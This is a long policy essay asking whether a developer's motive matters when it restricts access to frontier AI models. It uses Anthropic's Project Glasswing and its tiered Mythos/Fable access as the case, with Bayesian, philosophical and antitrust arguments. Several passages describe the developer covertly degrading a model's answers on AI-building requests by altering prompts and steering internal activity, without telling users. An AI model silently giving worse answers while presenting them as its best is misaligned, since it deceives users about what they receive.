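# Does Motive Matter When Safety Restrictions on AI Access Concentrate Capability?

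## What does restricting access to an AI model put in place?

Companies that develop large AI models usually sell access to them over the internet, and anyone with an account can use most of them. Developers and governments have begun to limit who can use some frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. They usually do this to prevent misuse, because a model that can find a security hole in a hospital's software can also help someone attack the hospital. An access restriction is any rule or mechanism that lets some people use a model, or one of its capabilities, and shuts others out. It can prevent real harm, but it also gives whoever runs it power over everyone who wants to use the model.

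The American AI company Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026. The project is an unusually elaborate example of restricted access, and its design changed several times in its first eight months.

### Hosted models and open-weight models

A model of this kind is a very large file of numbers called weights. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, describes them as the settings that a model learns during training and that make up its digital "brain". To run the model, a computer loads the weights and uses them to calculate a reply to the text it receives. With a hosted model, the weights stay on a computer that belongs to the developer or to a cloud company working with the developer, and the user only sends text and receives text back.

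Most of the power in an access restriction comes from the fact that every request passes through machines the user doesn't control. Whoever runs those machines can check the account against a list and refuse the request, keep a copy of the exchange, or switch the model off. If they switch it off, the user can't keep running it, because the user never had the model file.

They can also make the answers worse without telling the user. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately weakened the model's answers to requests about building advanced AI and gave users no notice, as the newsletter The Batch reported in *Behold Mythos!* (2026). Its methods included altering the user's request and steering the model's internal activity. Anthropic had disclosed the practice in the model's system card, the technical report that accompanies a release. Developers protested, and Anthropic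 quickly switched to refusing such requests or passing them to a weaker model, and it notified the user in either case.

A developer that publishes the weights gives all of this up. An open-weight model has trained parameters that anyone can download and run without the developer's permission. The developer can attach a licence and can train the model to refuse certain requests. But it can't watch what people do with their copies, stop them from retraining a copy to undo the refusals, or withdraw copies they have already downloaded. That is a serious drawback if the model is dangerous. It also means the developer can't cut off a hospital, a competitor or a foreign ministry that already has the file.

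### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to make generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) states that AI models can now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, the flaws that attackers use to break into computers. Within a few weeks the company had used Mythos Preview to find thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

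Attackers and defenders can both use a tool that finds flaws, and Anthropic expected such tools to spread soon. It said it restricted access to give defenders a head start, so that the people who maintain the most widely used software could repair it first. It used vetted access, in which only users approved in advance may use a model or its less restricted version. Eleven outside partners joined at the launch, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, for a total of roughly 50. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

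Membership came with terms on what partners could do with their findings, so the restriction on who could use the model also affected what its users could tell other people. Quartz (2026) reported that in May, amid pressure from lawmakers, Anthropic loosened its rules on sharing information outside the programme. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, had written to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that no contract should stop anyone from warning others about urgent cyber risks.

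By 2 June, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. That day, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 further members from more than 15 countries, including organisations in power, water, healthcare and communications. Each had to meet security requirements before getting access. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access. The project now had about 200 members, but Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need tools of this kind.

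### One model under two names

Anthropic released a version to the public on 9 June, nine weeks after the launch. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how abrupt the change was. Anthropic released the same underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with filters. Claude Mythos 5, with some of the filters lifted, went to Glasswing partners, the US government and approved biology researchers, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*.

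The filters are classifiers. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) quotes Anthropic's description of them as separate AI systems that detect potential misuse and prevent the main model from responding. If a classifier flags a request about cybersecurity, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, can answer it instead. Anthropic reported in the system card that Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, while Mythos 5 scores far ahead on tests such as exploit development. Public and vetted users send requests to the same weights, and server settings determine how much of the model's ability each group gets.

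Only a week earlier, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had safeguards strong enough to release Mythos-level capabilities to everyone. The rerouting probably explains most of this apparent inconsistency. Fable 5's filters keep the advanced cyber capability from the public, which is easier than separating its good uses from its bad ones.

### The parts, as of December 2026

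Anthropic kept widening access after June. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) describes how the company extended Mythos 5's cyber capabilities to more defenders in August through security companies' products. On 6 October, Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program and said Glasswing members would move into the programme's top tier. It released the current models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same division as in June, with Fable open to everyone and Mythos available by application, and a parallel scheme for biomedical researchers.

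Restricting access to a model starts with holding its weights centrally, on servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners run. The other rules depend on the weights staying there, because a thief with a copy could ignore those rules.

Then there is the list of approved users. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers:

| Tier | Who can apply | Typical work | Approved users | Target for a decision |
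|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations only | Authorised break-in tests, exploit development | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Organisations only | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Up to 25 | None |

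Applicants go through identity checks to get onto the list. An individual needs a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. The two upper tiers also require background checks and devices that the organisation controls. Anthropic and the US government together review every application for Specialized Access. An applicant who fails can try again after seven days.

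Filters on requests apply to everyone, but less strictly to some users. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, flagged cybersecurity questions on Fable 5.2 go by default to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology questions to Opus 5, both weaker models. Approval for cyber work relaxes only the cyber filters, and some activities, such as extortion and election interference, remain prohibited in every tier.

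Anthropic can use stored records to look for misuse after it happens. Fable users must by default let the company keep their data for 30 days, and the verification programme also requires retention, with exemptions for some organisations. Forrester pointed out that this puts safety monitoring close to "potential government visibility", since officials can ask for stored records.

Access can be shut off at several scales. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw a member's access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. If an organisation on Anthropic's developer platform exceeds its limit of approved users, all its workspaces lose the special access until it is back within the limit. A whole model can also become unavailable, as Fable 5 did for a time in 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access.

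The remaining part is the less restricted version, here Mythos. A developer could instead refuse everybody, but offering this version makes a place on the list worth having and the person who keeps the list important. The controller is whoever can in practice grant, refuse, alter or withdraw access at a given time. For Mythos that is mainly Anthropic, although the cloud companies that host the model could presumably also stop serving it.

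In late November Anthropic tightened the restriction again. Amodei disclosed in an essay of 30 November that the company had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" because its misuse classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable ones. Johnson (2026) quotes the passage in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. The pause applies to new models, and Fable 5.2 remains on sale. Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring. Outside evaluators, including the testing organisation METR, have "employee-like access" to Anthropic's models.

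Some headlines confused this pause on release, which affects who can use an existing model, with a training delay described in the same essay, which affects when a new model will exist. Anthropic has put off pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of building it, by at least six weeks. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, the main purpose is to gain time to secure the weights and improve the model's alignment, roughly how well it follows human intentions and values.

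Anthropic's competitor OpenAI has built a similar system. On 14 April 2026, a week after Glasswing began, it announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant that is more permissive for vetted users. It planned to extend its Trusted Access for Cyber programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, all of whom would have to pass verification. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from limiting what models can do to checking who is using them. OpenAI said it aimed to admit legitimate users of any size by objective criteria, though the rollout began with a limited group of vetted vendors, organisations and researchers, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* notes. The programme is now called Daybreak Access and has two tiers, Blue and Red, with identity verification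 and hardware security keys. Anthropic started with a short list of large institutions and OpenAI with a verification scheme open to individuals, but by December both had tiers, ID checks and room for individual applicants.

### Two ways to judge it

Judging Glasswing by motive means asking why Anthropic adopted it. Much of the record fits the stated reason. The model was dangerous in the way Anthropic described, and the company paid for much of the early defensive work and let more people in over time. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or a large part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Someone who believes him has grounds to trust the company with decisions that outsiders can't check, and to expect it to use its "sole discretion" sensibly in cases that no rule covers. Some observers suspect a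 marketing exercise, and anyone who shares that suspicion will distrust the same tiers and filters. Judged by motive, the restriction has a great deal in its favour if Anthropic is sincere, but if it isn't, good results so far are partly luck.

A structural judgement considers what power Glasswing creates and who could come to hold it, whatever the reasons for the restriction. Anthropic can decide which companies, utilities and public bodies get the strongest tools for finding holes in their own systems, and which have to wait. It holds records of what many of them ask. It can also change what the filters cover. In June 2026, Fable 5's filters covered hacking, biology and the building of advanced AI, a field in which Anthropic has competitors. Someone could use these controls for a purpose other than the original one, which is called repurposing, and that person need not be anyone now at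 the company. Anthropic's shares have traded on the Nasdaq since November, so its owners can change, and the US government already has a part in reviewing the top tier. Much depends on whether users could go elsewhere. If they couldn't, Anthropic would have exclusive control, which means that one controller, or a few acting together, decides who may use a capability that others cannot get elsewhere. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and OpenAI already offers a cyber model, although it too checks who may use it. At the launch Anthropic suggested that an independent body might be the best home for large cybersecurity projects like this one in the medium term. On a structural judgement, that move would be significant even if everyone at Anthropic was sincere.

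## What can motive tell us about a restriction?

Anyone who wants to judge Project Glasswing by Anthropic's motive has to infer it from what the company said and did. Since April 2026, people have proposed at least five reasons why Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview: to prevent attacks, to save scarce computing power, to stop rivals from copying the model, to sell to large companies, and to get publicity. Most of the public evidence fits several of these reasons.

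### Why did Anthropic withhold Mythos?

In the system card for Mythos, Anthropic gave the same official reason for withholding the model as it had at the launch, that a tool for finding flaws would also help attackers. It rated the catastrophic risks it tracks, such as help with biological weapons, as low, so its case for withholding Mythos rested on hacking. Anthropic added in a footnote that its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, had not required the decision. This counts slightly in the company's favour, because it went further than its own rules required, but it also means outsiders have no rule to check the decision against.

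The software developer Simon Willison, who was not among the trusted partners, found the security risks credible and thought the delay a reasonable trade-off.

The analyst Ben Thompson agreed that defenders should get to use Mythos first, but in Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute* he pointed to other reasons for limiting it, including a shortage of computing power. Anthropic already had too few chips for its existing models, and a general release would have made the shortage worse, especially among subscribers who don't pay by usage. The Information's *Anthropic's Success Sparks Server Crunch* reports that the company's annualised sales more than doubled to $19 billion in the first two months of the year while its service became less reliable. The article also quotes an unpublished blog post, which Anthropic had exposed by accident, in which the company called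 Mythos "very expensive" to serve and wrote that the model would have to become "much more efficient before any general release".

Amodei has denied that resources were the reason. The draft doesn't refute him, since a model can be both dangerous and expensive. But it shows that somebody at Anthropic had written down cost as an obstacle to general release before Glasswing began, and cost probably had some effect on the timing.

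The public release of Fable 5 in June doesn't settle the matter either. By then Anthropic had its filters ready, as one would expect if misuse had been the obstacle. It had also been signing deals for more computing power. In an interview with Bloomberg's Emily Chang, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), Amodei mentioned agreements with Google and Amazon and said a company with enough demand could get more capacity, though it "might just take a month or two".

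Another possible motive is to stop distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. Thompson quotes Anthropic's accusation that the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax collected over 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A rival can't easily distil a model that only about 50 vetted organisations can use. Thompson thinks preventing distillation benefits Anthropic financially, because cheap copies would force down its prices and customers who ran them would compete with it for chips. It also has a safety benefit, because a copy would lack Anthropic's filters. When Fable 5 went on sale, Axios reported that its filters also covered some distillation requests, so the same mechanism protected both the public and the company's lead.

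Thompson also noted that Glasswing gave access to a limited number of companies that were able and willing to pay a lot. This fits the sales explanation, though not perfectly, because Anthropic also offered large credits and admitted nonprofits that maintain widely used software. That is an odd way to maximise short-term revenue, but it could be a good way to win customers. According to a summary published with the Bloomberg interview, Amodei said that withholding Mythos had hurt Anthropic commercially.

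Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, favoured the publicity explanation, accusing Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" in April on the Core Memory podcast episode *The Great Reset At OpenAI*. Altman runs Anthropic's main competitor, so his motives are open to the same question. A few weeks later, OpenAI restricted a model of its own. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5-Cyber would go only to vetted defenders of critical infrastructure, and that a source familiar with the model considered it roughly on par with Mythos. If restricting such a model is a marketing trick, OpenAI used it too. More likely, both companies saw a real danger and also knew that a restricted model attracts attention.

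Thompson compared Anthropic's habit of introducing models by their dangers to the boy who cried wolf, but he noted that the wolf does eventually come. A company that has exaggerated past dangers can still be right about a later one. He thought Glasswing was worth supporting even if Mythos was less dangerous than advertised, because some later model would be dangerous enough to justify it.

### Why a company may have no single motive

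By June, Thompson had a different explanation. In Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, he argued that Anthropic's people really believe what they say about safety, and called it "the most beautiful coincidence in the world" that their policies also keep turning out to be good for business.

One of Thompson's examples is the 30-day data retention that came with Fable 5. Anthropic justified it on safety grounds and applied it even to business customers it had promised no retention. Records of real work are also among the most valuable material for improving a model. Anthropic said it would not train on them, but Thompson noted that it had taken no steps, such as storing the data with a third party, to guarantee this in future.

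His other main example is the secret weakening of Fable 5's answers about building advanced AI, which Anthropic abandoned after protests. In the system card, the company said it didn't want to speed up other developers who might lack adequate safeguards, and that it expected the measure to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Thompson concluded that Anthropic doesn't think anyone else should be building frontier models and had shown it was willing to alter its product in secret to get its way. mtslive, in *The Day After Mythos*, was more sympathetic, inclined to take Anthropic at its word and thinking the filters on hacking and biology sensible. But mtslive was also uneasy that trusted AI researchers had no equivalent of Glasswing, so nobody outside Anthropic could apply to use the unrestricted model to develop AI, as its staff could.

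This is weaker evidence of a commercial motive than it seems. Anthropic had said it was worried about the overall pace of AI development, and giving the model to trustworthy researchers elsewhere would also have increased that pace. Anthropic's own use of the model is harder to explain this way, unless one accepts its view that a careful developer should stay ahead. People who sincerely hold that view will do most of what a ruthless competitor would do.

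Thompson compares Anthropic to Apple, which has always presented self-serving decisions as good for its users, and has often been right. He both respects and fears how Anthropic's mission, staff and business align. People who dislike how Apple runs things can live without a smartphone, but he doubts they could ignore a company with superintelligence so easily. He also thinks people who are sure of their good intentions find it easier to excuse bad actions.

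A more basic difficulty is that a company may not have a single motive. Suppose five executives vote on whether to withhold a model. Two of them fear attacks, two want to save computing power, and one wants to stop copying. The vote to withhold is unanimous, but no reason has a majority. No single reason was necessary either. If the two who fear attacks changed their minds, the other three would still win the vote, and the same goes for each of the other reasons. "Congress Is a 'They,' Not an 'It'", a 1992 article by the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle, makes a similar argument about legislatures.

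Commercial interest can also influence policy when everyone involved is sincere. If employees propose ten safety measures in good faith, five of which would make money and five of which would lose it, managers with budgets to meet will probably adopt more of the profitable ones. Each adopted measure would have an honest safety case, but the overall selection would be skewed towards profit. Interviewing the people responsible would not reveal this skew, because they all acted in good faith.

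Amodei told Chang that Anthropic chose a business model compatible with its values. It sells mainly to companies, which he thinks care about trust and long-term relationships, whereas consumer products often reward addictive design. He admitted that values and business still conflict, but said Anthropic faces far fewer hard choices than it otherwise would. This is a sensible way to run a company that wants to keep its principles, but it also makes those principles harder to observe, because outsiders learn most about a company's priorities when it has to choose between them.

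As a reader commented under the mtslive article, when a safety restriction also protects the company's competitive position, outsiders can't tell whether safety or competition motivated it, even if the company is sincere.

### How much should a safety statement persuade anyone?

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, helps show which evidence is worth looking for. Suppose an observer is 70% confident that a company is sincere, meaning it adopted a restriction mainly to prevent harm. The company then publishes a statement about its commitment to safety. The statement should raise the observer's confidence only to the extent that sincere companies make such statements more often than insincere ones.

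Say that sincere companies make them 99% of the time and insincere ones 90% of the time, since words are cheap and customers like to hear them. The new level of confidence is

(0.70 × 0.99) ÷ (0.70 × 0.99 + 0.30 × 0.90) = 0.693 ÷ 0.963 ≈ 0.72.

The statement has raised the observer's confidence from 70% to about 72%. Now suppose the company lets an outsider overrule its decisions about who gets access. This is uncomfortable for any company, but it is much worse for one that secretly wants to use the restriction against its rivals. If 40% of sincere companies and 5% of insincere ones would accept it, the calculation becomes

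(0.70 × 0.40) ÷ (0.70 × 0.40 + 0.30 × 0.05) = 0.280 ÷ 0.295 ≈ 0.95.

The table adds the results for a company that does the opposite. All the numbers are illustrative; nobody has measured these rates.

| What the company does | Sincere companies that do it | Insincere companies that do it | Confidence in sincerity afterwards (70% before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a safety statement | 99% | 90% | 72% |
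| Makes no safety statement | 1% | 10% | 19% |
| Lets an outsider overrule it | 40% | 5% | 95% |
| Keeps the final say | 60% | 95% | 60% |

Most sincere companies in this example keep the final say, so keeping it is weak evidence of insincerity, and the observer's confidence that the company is sincere falls only to 60%. But reading more statements won't raise that confidence well above 70%, particularly because a company that has made one statement will probably make the next one too.

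The same reasoning applies to withholding a model. Suppose that 80% of sincere companies would withhold a model as good at hacking as Mythos. If insincere companies had plenty of chips and eager customers, perhaps only 10% of them would withhold it, and seeing a company do so would raise confidence in its sincerity from 70% to 95%. If chips were scarce and the model were expensive to run, 60% of insincere companies might withhold it, and confidence would rise only to about 76%. Even if Amodei is right that the computing shortage had nothing to do with the decision, outsiders can learn less from the decision because the shortage would also give an insincere company a reason to withhold the model.

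A company's sacrifices are good evidence of its sincerity when they would hurt an insincere company more than a sincere one, or when only a sincere company would think them worthwhile. Bau (2026), in *Dario's Weird Race to the Top*, recalls that OpenAI withheld its language model GPT-2 in 2019 because it might be too dangerous. To Bau this felt like theatre, because OpenAI had nothing to lose and the model turned out to be harmless. Anthropic had more to lose in April 2026 because people wanted to buy its product, but how much more is uncertain, since it could not have served all those customers anyway. Its earlier decision to cut off access from China may be better evidence. According to the summary of the Bloomberg interview, this cost several hundred million dollars, a significant share of the company's revenue at the time. But the decision also benefited the business, because the developers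 that Anthropic accuses of copying its models are Chinese.

Thompson's complaint about the stored data fits this framework well. A promise not to train on customers' records is easy to make. Handing the records to an independent custodian would have inconvenienced Anthropic whatever its plans were, but it would have been a real loss only if Anthropic meant to break the promise. By not doing it, the company missed a chance to make its promise more credible.

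The public seems to view corporate statements similarly. Willison (2026) quotes a comment from August in which Amodei blames public hostility to AI on "a crisis of trust" that goes back decades. Amodei thinks people always suspect companies, governments and the technology industry of looking for new ways to take advantage of them, and that a cheerful marketing campaign would not help.

Sincerity can lead some people to refuse oversight, which complicates the example of the outside overseer. If a company's leaders believe that nobody else takes the danger seriously enough, as Thompson thinks Anthropic's do, they will expect an outsider to make worse decisions than they would. If only 10% of sincere companies of this kind would let an outsider overrule them, an observer who saw a company do so would be about 82% confident that it was sincere, not 95%. The observer would also have learned that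 the company will accept correction, which may matter more to someone who has to live with the restriction than what its leaders feel.

### Does a good motive make a restriction permissible?

Even if everybody knew exactly why Anthropic had withheld Mythos, philosophers would still disagree about how much its motive matters to whether it acted rightly.

According to the doctrine of double effect, which philosophers usually trace to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence, motive can matter a great deal. It is sometimes permissible to cause a harm that one foresees but does not intend, even though causing the same harm on purpose would be wrong. The usual version has four conditions: the act must not be wrong in itself, the person must intend only the good effect, the harm must not be the means to the good effect, and the good must be important enough to justify the harm.

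The standard example has two bomber pilots in a just war. One bombs a munitions factory, knowing that the explosion will also kill children nearby. The other bombs the same place to break the enemy's morale by killing the children. Many people feel that the first pilot may be acting permissibly and that the second is a murderer, even if the same people die.

An access restriction also has harmful side effects. Some security researchers can't get the tool they need, and some competitors fall behind. A developer that accepts these effects to prevent attacks could satisfy the four conditions. If it adopted the same restriction to hold its competitors back, it would fail the second condition. Under this doctrine, the same filter with the same results could be permissible at one company and wrong at another.

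The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson argues in "Self-Defense" (1991) that whether an act is permissible doesn't depend on the intention behind it. She imagines a pilot who asks whether he may bomb a munitions factory near a children's hospital. She thinks it would be absurd to answer that it depends on what he would intend when he dropped the bombs. He needs to know about the factory, the hospital and the war, and examining his own intentions won't help him. Thomson accepts that a pilot who wanted to kill children would be a bad person, but she thinks people have confused this judgement of the pilot with a judgement of the bombing.

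T. M. Scanlon developed this idea in *Moral Dimensions* (2008). He distinguishes between whether an act is permissible and what it means, which is roughly what the person's reasons reveal about their attitude to others. Whether an act is permissible usually depends on the considerations for and against it, which are the same whoever does it. Its meaning depends on which of those considerations moved the person. If a company patched a dangerous flaw only to embarrass a competitor, the act would be permissible, even required, but the motive would still reveal something unpleasant about the company.

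On this view, if Mythos could really find thousands of serious vulnerabilities and maintainers needed time to repair them, there was a strong case for restricting it for a while. That case would be just as strong if Anthropic's executives had mainly been thinking about publicity. Similarly, even if OpenAI was sincere in 2019, its sincerity did not make GPT-2 dangerous. Willison's and Thompson's early support for Glasswing rested on the security problem, not on the purity of Anthropic's intentions.

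Warren Quinn defended double effect in 1989 by arguing that when someone deliberately uses people, or involves them in a plan that requires their harm, they have a complaint that people harmed as a by-product do not. A competitor whose work Anthropic set out to obstruct might reasonably feel more wronged than one caught by a broad filter. Some acts also seem to be wrong because of the state of mind behind them. For example, a false statement is an honest mistake rather than a lie if the speaker believes it.

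Scanlon's view can accommodate much of this, because he allows that intentions sometimes affect permissibility indirectly, for instance when people are entitled to expect someone to act for certain reasons. If a developer said a restriction was for safety when it knew the reason was commercial, it would be deceiving its users and perhaps regulators, and they could justly complain. Whether the developer should lift the restriction is a separate question, and if the model was dangerous, the answer might be no.

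On balance, Thomson and Scanlon seem right about such restrictions. Double effect is most plausible when someone does a terrible thing to an identifiable victim. A government deciding whether to allow Glasswing, or a hospital deciding whether to rely on it, is in much the same position as someone advising the pilot. It needs to know what the restriction does to people and whether a less harmful one would work as well.

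### How courts treat intent

Competition law has dealt with a version of this problem for over a century. Companies often agree to limit trade, or use a strong market position to exclude others, and then say they had good intentions.

The leading American statement on this question comes from *Chicago Board of Trade v. United States* (1918). The Board ran the city's grain exchange. In 1906 it adopted a rule that members could buy grain still on its way to Chicago only at the special session's closing price between the end of that session and the next morning's opening. The government sued, calling this price-fixing. The Board replied that it had wanted to limit trading hours and to break the hold of a few warehouse owners on this part of the trade. The trial court refused to consider the rule's history and purpose.

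The Supreme Court decided that the trial court had been wrong to do so, and upheld the rule. Justice Louis Brandeis wrote that a court should look at the business concerned, conditions before and after the rule, its effects, and the reasons for adopting it. He thought intent mattered because "knowledge of intent may help the court to interpret facts and to predict consequences", not because it could save a bad rule or condemn a good one.

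In a later case about safety, *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that members who competed on price would do cheap and dangerous work. The Supreme Court struck down the ban, holding that the law did not allow the argument that competition itself was too dangerous for their profession. It therefore did not have to find that the engineers were insincere.

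European law is, if anything, more explicit. The treaties prohibit a company with a dominant market position from abusing it, and in *Hoffmann-La Roche* (1979) the European Court of Justice called abuse an "objective concept" concerning the company's behaviour and its effect on the structure of the market. In *Tomra* (2012) the court confirmed that the European Commission may consider an intention to harm competition but doesn't have to prove one. The court added that a company can't disprove abuse by showing that it intended to compete fairly.

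*Hilti* (1991) is the case closest to the dispute over AI filters. Hilti made nail guns and the cartridges and nails they used. It used its strong position in cartridges to make it hard for customers to use other companies' nails, and defended this by saying those nails were unsafe in its guns. The EU's Court of First Instance rejected the defence. Britain had laws against dangerous products and authorities to enforce them, and Hilti had never asked those authorities to rule on the nails. The court held that it was not a dominant company's role to remove products it considered dangerous on its own initiative.

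Hilti might well have believed what it said. Its failure to approach the authorities was some evidence that it didn't, just as keeping the final say is some evidence against the sincerity of the company in the example above. But the court's objection would have applied even if Hilti was sincere, because deciding which nails were safe was someone else's job. An AI developer could fairly answer that in April 2026 there was no such authority to approach, or none with the necessary expertise. The parallel is also legally limited because the rules on abuse apply only to dominant companies, and it isn't obvious that Anthropic is one when OpenAI offers a comparable model.

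Courts do give intent more weight when an action's effects haven't happened yet, because intent helps them predict those effects. In the United States, a plaintiff who accuses a company of *attempting* to monopolise a market has to prove that the company specifically intended to do so. Oliver Wendell Holmes explained in *Swift & Co. v. United States* (1905) that when someone's actions aren't enough to produce a harmful result by themselves, the intention to go on and produce it is what makes that result likely. European courts use intent similarly for prices that could be predatory or merely low. In *AKZO* (1991), the Court of Justice ruled that prices which cover a company's variable costs but not its total costs are abusive if they are part of a plan to eliminate a competitor.

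### What motive is good for

People often have to judge an access restriction before they know how it will be used. Nobody knew in April what Anthropic would do with Glasswing in October, and Glasswing's terms left much to the company's discretion. Anyone who had to decide quickly whether to cooperate had little to base the decision on besides their opinion of the people in charge.

Motive helps with such forecasts because people adjust what they do to get what they want. The philosopher Michael Bratman made this point about the two pilots in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). Both drop the same bombs, but they would respond differently to the same news. The pilot who means to kill the children will avoid doing anything that might cause the enemy to evacuate them, while the pilot who wants to destroy the factory has no reason to avoid it.

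A developer that only wants to prevent attacks will welcome a new filter that stops hackers and bothers fewer researchers. One that wants to hold back competitors will find fault with the new filter or point to a new danger. Once equally capable models are freely available elsewhere, the first developer should lose interest in its restriction, while the second will look for a reason to keep it. An observer who has judged the motive correctly can predict these responses. Such predictions are especially valuable for decisions that no rule covers, and any restriction on a new technology will involve many of those.

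A forecast based on motive becomes less reliable over time, even if nobody becomes less sincere, because the staff changes. Amodei said in *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* that he spends probably half his time talking to staff about the company's culture. He worries more that new employees will bring in the habits of the large technology companies they came from than that the values of Anthropic's leaders will change. Even a good judgement of Anthropic's motives in April 2026 may not describe the company after new people join.

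Motive also guides blame. Suppose a vetted user passes Mythos to criminals, or a filter cuts off a hospital during an attack. If the developer honestly tried to prevent this, it made a mistake, and the sensible response is to help it do better. If it knew about the weakness and kept quiet to protect its sales, its customers should stop trusting its other assurances as well. The damage may be the same in both cases, but people are right to react differently because they have to decide how to deal with the company afterwards.

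Amodei himself judged OpenAI by motive. He told Chang that he had valid disagreements with OpenAI about safety when he worked there, but that these alone would not have made him leave. He said he left because he had come to feel that he couldn't trust people, that their values were not what they claimed, and that they weren't "in it for the reasons that they say". OpenAI's leaders would presumably dispute this. But Amodei had worked with them, and had seen the kind of private conversations and small decisions that hardly any outsider sees at Anthropic. Judging by motive works best among colleagues, and most people affected by an access restriction will never work with those who run it.

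Motive is perhaps most useful for finding people who will accept limits on their own power. A developer that cares only about preventing misuse loses little by giving up the ability to use the restriction for anything else. It may even welcome the limits, because they would make its promises easier to believe. A developer with other plans has a lot to lose. So it makes sense for anyone negotiating how to set up a restriction to look for a sincere partner and ask for the limits early, while that partner is still in charge.

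Amodei's strategy for the rest of the industry doesn't depend on sincerity. He wants the trustworthy companies to adopt good standards together, so that the others look bad if they refuse. He said that some companies already "grudgingly do the right thing" while pretending to do something different. He seems content with that result, and he doesn't expect their motives to improve first.

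## Why object to control by someone who means well?

Even if everyone at Anthropic is sincere, a hospital that checks its software with Mythos can do so only as long as Anthropic lets it. Republican political philosophers, whose tradition dates back to ancient Rome and is unrelated to the American party, think this kind of dependence makes people less free even if nobody ever interferes with them. This is the main philosophical argument for judging a restriction by its structure.

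### The kindly master and the doorkeeper

The standard republican example is a slave with a kind master. The master gives him no orders and never punishes him, so he spends his days more or less as he likes. Republicans find it absurd to call this slave free, though he seems to be free if freedom means that other people don't interfere, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin thought. The seventeenth-century English republican Algernon Sidney wrote that "he is a slave who serves the best and gentlest man in the world" (quoted in Ingham and Lovett 2019, *Republican Freedom, Popular Control, and Collective Action*).

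Philip Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, builds on Berlin's comparison of a free choice to a set of open doors. All the doors must be open, including those the person doesn't want to go through, because otherwise a prisoner could become free by learning to enjoy prison. Pettit adds a doorkeeper who can shut any door whenever he likes. Even if he leaves them open for years, people go through only because he lets them, and this is still true if he is kind or wishes he didn't have the power. The developer of a hosted model is much like the doorkeeper, since every request goes through its servers.

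Republican political theorists call this condition domination. A person is dominated when someone else has unchecked power to interfere with them, even if the other never uses it. In *Freedom as Antipower*, Pettit (1996) says that one person dominates another to the extent that he can interfere, "with impunity and at will", in choices that the other is in a position to make.

*Digital Domination* (Hamilton 2025) applies these conditions to AI. Most of its cases are about advertising and social media algorithms, but one is about access. When Victor Miller used ChatGPT to create a chatbot candidate for mayor, OpenAI blocked his access in order to end the campaign. Hamilton allows that this may seem reasonable, but he is troubled that a company made a decision about an election without government oversight.

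### Applying the conditions to a developer

Pettit defines interference as a more or less intentional worsening of someone's choices. If Mythos is slow because Anthropic has too few chips, nobody has interfered with its users. Pettit thinks people can interfere with an option by removing it, by attaching a burden to it, or by misleading someone about it, and a developer can do all three. Revoking an account removes an option, and requiring a customer to hand over 30 days of records attaches a burden to one. The secret weakening of Fable 5's answers in June misled people about what they were getting. A researcher who got a poor answer might have blamed the question or concluded that the model wasn't very good. Secret weakening is worse than refusal in one respect, because someone who knows about a refusal can complain or try another supplier.

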